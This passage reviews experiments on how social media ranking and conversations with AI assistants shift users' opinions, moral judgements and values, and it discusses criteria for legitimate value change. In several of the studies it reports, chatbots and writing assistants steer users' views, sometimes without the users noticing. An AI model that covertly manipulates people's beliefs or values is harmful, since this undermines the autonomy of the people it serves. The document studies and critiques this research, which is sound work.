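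The difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off may have other causes. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to control what one sees. The algorithmic feed was also the default, so many people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, and the experiment may not have captured their first exposure.

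Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer from the behaviour of two different groups that its effects persist. A direct test would require returning the newly exposed users to the chronological feed and surveying them again some months later.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

In 2020, academics and Meta collaborated on experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. In one of them, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced people's algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for up to three months. People saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

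The X experiment suggests that this may be because the participants had already been using the algorithm. The researchers tested only the effect of switching it off, and doing so made no difference on X either. Any influence the algorithm had on whom people followed would have come before the experiment.

This explanation works less well for another of the Meta experiments. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, demoted everything from friends, groups and Pages that shared a user's political leaning, including those the user had chosen to follow. The three-month experiment included 23,377 people. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what users saw, but none of eight measures of political attitudes changed. The study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, so it would probably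 have detected a shift as large as the one on X.

In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70%, again without measurable effects on attitudes. But the average user had seen few posts from such sources to begin with.

Facebook users also saw few political posts. These made up 6.9% of the median user's feed in Nyhan and colleagues' data, compared with nearly half of the feed in the X experiment. The two teams classified posts differently, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap. A change to the feed may affect political attitudes much more on a platform where people go to argue about politics.

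The results also conflict less than they first appear to. Affective polarisation, one of the main outcomes in the Facebook study, did not change there or on X. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events, which may be easier to influence. But Nyhan and colleagues also asked about policy issues and candidates and found no effect, so the choice of questions explains only part of the difference.

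Nyhan and colleagues suggest that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises people. They tested only removal, for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that their experiment could not capture the effects of many earlier years on Facebook. If those years had made people's attitudes harder to change, newer users might have responded more, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

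Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Guess and colleagues did not account for this change, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* For part of the study, the comparison group therefore used an unusual version of the algorithm.

Experiments in which people left Facebook provide some support for the idea that the accounts people follow affect their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated their accounts in 2018 became less politically polarised. Leaving Facebook removes the posts of followed accounts, but it also removes everything else on the site, frees up time and changes where people get their news, so the effect may have little to do with whom they followed.

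### Feeds with more or less hostility

A feed could influence people more through its tone than through its political slant. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X with a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

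The experiment took place in July and August 2024 and lasted ten days, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of altered feeds. Of the 1,256 participants, 727 were in a test of reducing hostile posts and 529 were in a test of adding them. Each test had its own control group. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

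People who saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party, while those who saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are rough, and the warming could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

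Removing posts had an effect here, unlike on Facebook. One likely reason is that the Facebook experiment barely changed how much hostility people saw. Demoting like-minded sources reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed. A researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain similarly said that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect.

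Piccardi and colleagues' results also somewhat support Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding posts matters more than removing them. The researchers moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feed in one test and inserted only 11 a day in the other, yet the effects were about equally large. But people would never have scrolled down to some of the demoted posts anyway, and the inserted posts were chosen to match their political views, so the two tests don't fairly compare the effect per post.

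While people were using the altered feeds, those who saw less hostility rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. When the researchers asked about emotions again after the experiment, the differences were no longer significant.

A longer experiment gives a better idea of whether such effects build up. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. One promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards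 their own. Their support for partisan violence and their empathy for the other side did not change significantly.

Six months of altered feeds had no larger effect than a single week did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. Stray and colleagues suspect that users had finished adjusting to the new rankings. If so, the effect would last as long as the rankings did but would not grow. The comparison is loose, because most of the new rankings targeted hostility less directly, and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones.

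### Half an hour of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether video recommendations draw people towards extreme views. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a starting video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and one took the opposite side. For others, two took each side.

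The average session lasted 23 minutes. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched, but nearly all the effects on their opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates whose starting video was conservative moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question.

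Liu and colleagues argue that 23 minutes of exposure is a serious test, because the median in comparable persuasion experiments was 101 seconds. However, the slanted recommendations did not greatly change what people watched. Among conservatives, they raised the share of conservative videos people chose by 12 percentage points, or about half a video per person over four choices. Among liberals, the corresponding change was about a quarter of a video.

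In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose what to watch. They saw either videos that became steadily more extreme or videos that stayed at the same level. The increasing extremity made no difference to their views on the minimum wage. This counts against the popular idea of a "rabbit hole", at least within a single sitting. Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of susceptible people.

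Opinions might be easier to change on less familiar issues. Short exposures can affect some beliefs. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes a controlled experiment with about 1,500 people in which simple changes to how posts were selected and ranked affected what participants came to believe.

### How ranking changes what people post

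All these experiments changed which posts some people saw without changing which posts were available. Over time, ranking may also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Some messages spread further than others, and people who post learn which ones do and write more of them.

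Ceylan and Wood (2026) report in *From likes to trusts* that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts bring likes, even when the posts are inaccurate. They also found that rewarding accuracy instead reduced misinformation without lowering engagement. Readers' clicks can also change what later readers see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which the combination of rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking led people to consume more ideologically extreme content and made audiences more polarised.

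An experiment that randomly assigns people to different feeds would miss most of this effect, because both groups read posts by the same writers, who write with the algorithm in mind. Suppose that years of engagement ranking have taught people to post more insults, and that reading these has made every user 5 degrees colder towards the other party. Suppose also that the algorithmic feed shows slightly more of the insults than the chronological one, which makes its readers 1 degree colder still. The experiment would measure only the 1-degree difference between the groups, and would not detect the 5-degree fall that ranking caused in both.

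*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this as a limitation of the Meta experiment on chronological feeds. In its own study of Twitter, people felt better about their own political group and worse about the other one after reading tweets picked by the algorithm than after reading tweets from the chronological timeline. This suggests that the algorithm showed divisive tweets to more people, which gave writers who wanted a larger audience a reason to be divisive.

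The same process could also improve what people post. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a whole platform adopts them, because politicians, journalists and other prominent users would then have a reason to write more constructively.

The indirect route could be more important than the direct one, but no experiment described here has measured its effect on attitudes. To measure it, researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities whose members mostly read each other, then compare posts and opinions across communities. Only a platform could easily do that. Even then, television, politicians and other platforms would affect all the communities at once, and people would carry ideas from one to another.

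### From opinions to values

None of these experiments shows value drift, and most did not test whether the changes in opinion lasted. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks and did not report a later follow-up. Piccardi and colleagues waited one day before surveying people. Chmel and colleagues surveyed people again in January, after the quizzes had ended, and found that the effects on policy views had weakened since the election. The paid followers still directed around 10 percentage points more of their donations to liberal causes, so some of the influence lasted at least a few weeks.

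The questions also concerned particular issues and people. Someone who has read many posts about prices may rank inflation higher without caring more about security in general. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values before the experiment, but not in the survey afterwards.

Small changes in opinion can matter when they affect many people. About 21% of American adults use X, according to figures that Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, cites for Science Media Centre Spain. Laspra adds that journalists and politicians spread what they read on X through other media, so the algorithm may also influence people who don't use it. But Gauthier and colleagues studied only active users, and they expect weaker effects among people who use X less.

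The participants in the X experiment were about 50 years old on average, and even Chmel and colleagues, who focused on younger people, recruited nobody under 18. These results may be a poor guide to how a political feed would affect a teenager who is starting to use one, because she has fewer settled opinions and has not yet chosen most of the accounts she will follow.

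## Evidence that conversations with AI assistants change values

Four studies from 2026 tested whether people changed after conversations with AI assistants. One measured values in Schwartz's sense and found that they shifted during a conversation but had almost returned to where they started by the next task. In two others, chatbots argued for a moral view, and people's moral judgements were still different two weeks later. The fourth, a month-long trial, found a change in whom people wanted to talk to about personal matters.

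### A shift that had almost gone by the next task

Rahman and colleagues gave each of their 200 American participants three dilemmas from real online posts asking for advice. One poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who liked their current city. Another, aged 18, wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law. The third planned to move out of a home where he did most of the caring for a disabled sibling. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and then filled in a different third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

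In the second round, the only one that involved AI, 150 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers told the assistants to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

The main outcome was personal focus:

personal focus = average of the 7 personal items − average of the 10 social items

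The personal items cover openness to change and self-enhancement, and the social items cover conservation and self-transcendence. All the groups began slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than with the fixed text (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 more with Claude (0.46) and 0.31 more with Gemini (0.37). Someone who rated three of the seven personal items one step higher on the six-point scale would show a rise of 0.43.

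Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement. Self-transcendence appeared to fall mainly because centring the scores lowers some values when others rise. In the raw answers, people rated success and status as more important but did not report much less concern for others.

Besides being interactive, the conversations took about four minutes longer than the fixed text, and the assistants could raise new considerations, whereas the fixed text only restated those already in the dilemma. The extra time and the new considerations could each have contributed to the shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three assistants moved people in the same direction because commercial models tend to express the individualistic values of Western societies, but they did not test this explanation.

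By the third round, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had narrowed to between −0.06 and +0.08. About a third of this narrowing occurred because personal focus kept rising slowly in the control group. With only 50 people per group, each estimate could be wrong by roughly a quarter of a point, so a small shift may have remained.

A temporary shift in values can have lasting consequences. The woman with the video app might accept a job offer because a conversation with an assistant shifted her priorities that evening. She would still have the job if her priorities returned to normal the next day.

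### Moral judgements two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a chatbot that was instructed to change people's minds, unlike the assistants in the previous experiment, which had no position to defend. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and a judge taking on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant.

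After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for a stricter view if the rating was below 5, and in a random direction if the rating was exactly 5. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated all eight acts again 14 to 16 days later.

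| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Using the first rating to decide which way the chatbot argues creates a problem because unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by scores closer to average, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a student would usually rate the teacher's act at 6, but she is in a bad mood and rates it at 8. Two weeks later her rating will probably be nearer 6, whatever the chatbot said. Because the chatbot argues for a lower rating whenever the first one is high, the drop looks like persuasion.

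Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the neutral-topic acts into those people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Ratings didn't change significantly during the session in either group, but ratings of the acts that people discussed did. Regression therefore doesn't explain the immediate shift.

The check is less reassuring about the following two weeks. The neutral-topic acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, while the acts for which the chatbot had argued for leniency stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted independently of regression, but the two sets of ratings also moved closer together. If both had started at 7.5, and persuasion had immediately lowered one to 7.0 while regression later lowered the other to 7.1, only a fifth of the original half-point effect would remain. Comparing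 how much each set changed from the first rating to the last would show how much of the effect lasted, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

Their overall index of persuasion has a related weakness, since it can be higher for the acts people discussed than for neutral-topic acts even when nobody was persuaded. For the acts people discussed, it counts any movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and that direction is nearly always towards the middle of the scale. For neutral-topic acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so they partly cancel. The index divides each change by the first rating. If ratings of 3 and 8 each drift one point towards the middle without any persuasion, the average is (1/3 + 1/8) / 2 = 0.23 for acts people discussed but only (1/3 − 1/8) / 2 = 0.10 for neutral-topic acts. The actual averages after two weeks were 0.16 and 0.03.

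The experiment also had no control condition in which the chatbot discussed the same acts neutrally. Five minutes of careful thought about the teacher might have moderated extreme ratings even if the chatbot had taken no side.

Despite the paper's title, these ratings are closer to attitudes than to values. Someone who comes to judge the ruler-wielding teacher more leniently may value discipline more, or may have thought of a reason to excuse this teacher. The chatbot could also make the same person more lenient about the teacher and stricter about the judge, which need not reflect a consistent change in priorities. The researchers did not test whether the shifts extended to acts people had not discussed. They did ask how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and the effect on punishment disappeared within two weeks by their overall index.

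### When chance decides the direction

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of regression by randomly assigning 124 people to one of two chatbots. One reasoned from deontology, the view that morality consists in following moral rules, and the other from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

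Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later they discussed each dilemma with their chatbot and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without the chatbot. The researchers used these judgements to estimate two separate scores for each person, one for the inclination to follow rules and the other for the inclination to maximise well-being.

| Difference between the two groups | Straight after | Two weeks later |
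|---|---|---|
| Inclination to follow rules | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 standard deviations |
| Inclination to maximise well-being | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 standard deviations |

The groups were almost identical at the start, so the chatbots very probably caused the difference. Much of it remained after two weeks, although the gap in rule-following had shrunk by about 40% and the gap in maximising well-being by about 25%, a decay the paper describes as slight. If the gaps kept shrinking at those rates, about 4% of the first and 17% of the second would be left after twelve weeks. They might instead level off, but a single follow-up is not enough to tell.

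A general inclination to follow rules is closer to a value than a judgment about one teacher is. Lyu and colleagues also report that, in a second experiment, the shifts carried over to how people evaluated social and political policies. But they did not test whether following rules became more important to people than, say, success or pleasure.

### A month of daily conversations

An assistant can also change what people want without arguing for anything. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could choose both a chatbot and a human.

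| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People who discussed non-personal topics with ChatGPT hardly changed, so getting used to it was evidently not enough to make them want to confide in it. The paper concludes that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. However, willingness to choose AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group, even though the researchers classified only about 10% of the open-ended conversations as emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group. Either a few personal conversations are enough to shift preferences, or something else about choosing one's own topics matters too.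 The fall in people choosing a human was significantly larger than in the non-personal group only among those who discussed personal topics.

The groups also differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group already chose AI. With groups of about 330, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap. Dropout may be one reason, since the analysis covers fewer than 40% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot tended to leave the personal group, those who remained would be unusually open to it. The researchers adjusted for people's initial preference for AI and still found an effect, but they could not adjust for every way those who stayed might have differed.

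The same paper includes two experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger. They were assigned a partner at random, regardless of which they had asked for. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

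The paper presents this gap as a move towards AI, but the numbers of people who chose each partner beforehand suggest something different.

| Partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to strangers. They had expected to feel more judged than they did. The short experiments are therefore good evidence that people's choices depend on what they have just tried, but weaker evidence that AI draws people away from each other. The month-long trial is better evidence for that, though it had no group whose members talked to a human every day.

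These changes in preference may not be changes in values, since someone who takes her worries to ChatGPT may value her friends as much as ever. The researchers also did not record whom participants actually turned to. They asked the final question at the end of the 28 days, so the trial does not show whether the preference lasted after the daily conversations stopped.

### Why one shift faded and another lasted

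The studies differ in several ways that could explain why some shifts lasted longer than others.

| Study | Did the AI argue for a view? | Measure | Same questions each time? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Order of general values | No | One task later: shift almost gone |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes | Judgements of particular acts | Yes | Two weeks later: shift still there, size uncertain |
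| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | Judgements of 20 dilemmas | Yes | Two weeks later: shift smaller but still there |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, month-long trial | No | Preferred partner for personal issues | Yes | End of the 28 days: shift present |

The amount of conversation probably does not explain why one shift lasted and the other faded. Five minutes of conversation about each act produced a shift that people still reported two weeks later, while up to ten minutes about one dilemma produced a shift that faded by the next task.

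Directed persuasion is a more plausible cause of lasting change than balanced discussion. An assistant that argues for one side gives people reasons they can remember, whereas a balanced discussion may only make some considerations more prominent for a while. Directed conversations can have large immediate effects. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for positions on British policy in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The models moved people's agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply, and people may retain some of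 it.

But the two experiments that found lasting effects of persuasion also used the same cases each time. When a participant reads about the judge and his friend again, the case may remind her of the chatbot's argument or her previous answer. Two weeks is long enough to forget an exact rating, but probably not the gist of an argument. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, so nothing in the third round would have reminded participants of the earlier conversation.

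The outcomes also differ in what it takes for a change to last. A person can keep a changed verdict on one act by remembering one good reason, but a change in how she ranks her values has to hold up when she turns to a different problem, which may bring other values to mind. The third round may have brought other values to mind by replacing a conversation about one family's conflict with one about another family's.

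The most likely explanation combines these differences. Persuasion leads people to a conclusion about a case, and they return to that conclusion when they meet the case again. But Lyu and colleagues' policy results suggest that some of the effect extends beyond particular cases, so remembering those cases probably doesn't explain all of it.

An experiment could test whether these conversations cause value drift or only teach people arguments about particular cases. It would randomly assign people to persuasive or balanced conversations about the same dilemmas. Two weeks later, half of each group would judge the original dilemmas, half would judge new ones that involve the same principle, and everyone would complete a full values questionnaire. If only persuasive conversations had lasting effects, and only on judgments of the original dilemmas, people would have learned arguments about those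 cases. Value drift would also change judgments of the new dilemmas and answers to the questionnaire.

### Assistants that suggest the words

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

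*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant that suggested phrases in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without help. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a fixed list of the same arguments.

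About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that seeing the suggestions can be enough to change someone's opinion. But people who refuse every suggestion may differ from other writers in ways that affect their opinions, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person's opinion moved. Opinions shifted towards the assistant's position, but not in the control group.

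Both theories of how Owen might come to value what he does could explain this result. People may infer their opinion from the essay they have just written (self-perception) or adjust their opinion to match it (cognitive dissonance). The suggestions may also have just made one side's arguments easier to think of, in which case the effect might fade as quickly as the shift in values did. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

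Fixed text can also influence people who aren't writing anything. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results reported opinions closer to the summary's position than people who saw none. Summaries at the top of the page had a stronger effect than those in the middle. The fixed text in the experiment on values was meant to be neutral, but it may have influenced the control group similarly.

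### Whether people notice the influence

Dolan reports that most people who wrote with the biased assistant found its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. This is fairly direct evidence that people can change their opinions without noticing why.

The evidence from conversations is weaker. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that the participants were unaware of the persuasion. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

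Rahman and colleagues also tested whether people's opinions of an assistant predicted how far their values moved. Seven ratings, including likeability, intelligence and trust, together explained 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which was not statistically significant. A company therefore could not rely on satisfaction scores to find out whether its assistant was influencing users' values. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed a change in their values.

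People do not always reject an influence once they know about it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers were more opinionated when the writers had used AI. The writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about those changes.

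In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an answer that they knew came from an AI. They changed their answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, compared with 0.3% where it agreed. People sometimes follow advice they know comes from an AI, often with good reason, since the AI may be right.

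Warnings have had mixed results. In the second writing experiment, warning people that the assistant was biased, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that AI persuades people less when they see it as politically biased. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes when classifying tissue samples, a task they later did without its help.

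These results may differ because the warnings gave people different reasons to resist. Someone who thinks a chatbot favours the opposing party has a motive to distrust it, and someone classifying tissue can look at the sample again. A person writing about the death penalty has no correct answer to check against, and she may still find a biased assistant's argument good.

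## Which changes in a person's values are objectionable

Parents, teachers, friends and good arguments change what people care about, and few people object. So a feed or an assistant that changes someone's values isn't objectionable for that reason alone. Kanwal and Tran describe institutions that shape preferences on purpose. Public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking, and schools teach fairness and tolerance, in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's view that moral education should train desire through habit. Leaving people's values as they are isn't neutral either. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power has already shaped what people want from work and how much risk they accept.

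A useful criterion has to distinguish between cases like Daniel's and Bob's. In an example from Nora Ammann's essays on value change, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert with a friend. He suspects that he is missing something, spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love jazz as his friend does. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories until his feed shows him some and turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

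Most people would accept Daniel's change and object to Bob's. This is surely in part because jazz is harmless and most conspiracy theories are false. But a feed can make someone love jazz, and a friend can talk someone into a conspiracy theory, so anyone proposing a criterion has to specify whether the fault lies in the result or in how it came about. Strictly speaking, Daniel has gained a preference and Bob has gained beliefs and attitudes, and neither has necessarily reordered his values. Ammann uses "values" more broadly, so changes like Daniel's count as value changes.

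### Ammann's case that values can change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract by Ammann, argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Its premises are that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how values change.

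The main argument for the first premise is that nobody is born with a view on every situation they will face. When something new appears, such as reliable contraception, people have to form new values about it. Ammann distinguishes three ways this happens. A new value can replace an old one, as when someone gives up meat after changing her mind about the moral status of animals. It can join the old ones, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. Or an existing value can become more refined, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

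Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that people had these values all along in a hidden form. The child might grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a strong state because it keeps the peace. If both outcomes were really possible, the child did not already hold the adult value.

One reader of the essays objected that people's deepest values do not change, and that what Ammann calls value change affects only the means to those values. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will lose interest in the box when the chocolates are gone, but will still like chocolate. Ammann replied that one can always explain a change by supposing a deeper value that stayed the same. If a man takes up poetry, one can say that he was always seeking pleasure, but one could say the same if he had taken up jazz, so this does not explain why he chose poetry.

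This reply shows that the theory of fixed values is hard to test, but doesn't show that it is false. Still, the disagreement matters less than it seems. The same reader accepts that real people are confused about their values and that their values drift, and thinks people should not want to lose their deepest ones. So some changes are objectionable and others are not on that view too.

### How the change came about

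Ammann judges a change in values by the process that produced it. The change is more legitimate the more the person directed it and the more able she was to slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Daniel's change easily meets this criterion, because he decided to explore jazz and could have given up at any point. Ammann borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's idea that people can act on a partial grasp of something's value in order to appreciate it fully later. This explains how Daniel could reasonably pursue a taste he did not yet have.

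Ammann contrasts Daniel with Elsa, who comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same taste, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she acquired it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender suggests many videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann finds this case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to change, and the company's commercial interests influenced which videos the recommender suggested.

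The change in Bob's values is more objectionable than the change in Finley's because Bob started with an aversion. But the criterion is hard to apply to Bob. He can close the app whenever he likes, so in one sense he can correct the change. However, he may not notice it while it is happening, like the people who denied that a biased writing assistant had influenced them, and afterward he no longer wants to correct it. The ability to correct a change therefore has to include a real chance of noticing it in time.

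The criterion also gives an awkward result when someone comes to believe conspiracy theories in a different way from Bob. Suppose a man has an inkling that official accounts hide something, spends weeks reading about it on a friend's advice, and could stop at any time. He comes to believe conspiracy theories in the same way that Daniel came to like jazz, so the change is legitimate by this criterion. Ammann can accept this, because legitimacy in her sense is about procedure, and a fair procedure can have a bad outcome, as when a fair election produces a bad government. But people dislike Bob's case partly because he now believes false things, and that needs a separate objection.

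Readers raised several other difficulties in the comments on the essays:

- People take on the values of almost every new group they join, first as a mask and then sincerely. They seldom direct this, and most of it seems fine.
- Antidepressants can change what a person cares about by acting directly on the brain. Taking them voluntarily seems to make that acceptable, but not if the patient had no idea of a serious side effect.
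- Someone might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer, which then makes him more willing to take the next one. Each choice is free, but together they lead somewhere he would have refused to go.
- A person might endorse a change that cannot safely stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge.

In reply to the last objection, Ammann concedes that her criterion will sometimes rule out good changes, but she thinks giving it up would risk much worse. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process somehow let each person back out. The objection about groups is more damaging, because it applies to ordinary life. If Daniel had drifted into liking jazz because all his friends played it, he would have directed the change no more than Finley did, and hardly anyone would object. So self-direction can't be necessary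 for a change of taste to be acceptable, though it seems to be sufficient.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies a similar idea to real conversations with AI assistants. Its labelling instructions exclude genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. They also exclude cases in which the AI helps a user put into words a value she already held, and doubts that come from other influences, such as friends or therapy. These distinctions are sensible, but a feeling of authenticity is weak evidence of such learning, because a thoroughly convinced Bob would report it too.

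A system that records only a person's choices is less able to tell why they changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that a gradual shift in someone's moral choices could reflect a view she developed while making them, in which case the system should give more weight to her latest choices. The shift could also be noise, in which case the system should use a method that is robust to noise.

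### What the person wants to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, look for the difference in the person's meta-preferences, or what she wants to want. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes a film but wishes that she didn't. Someone else dislikes exercise and dislikes that about herself. Ashton and Franklin distinguish two further kinds of wish that bear on change:

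- A conative preference is about one's future preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine.
- A preference-change preference is about the means. A person may welcome a new taste that she acquires by learning and resent the same taste if someone instilled it in her.

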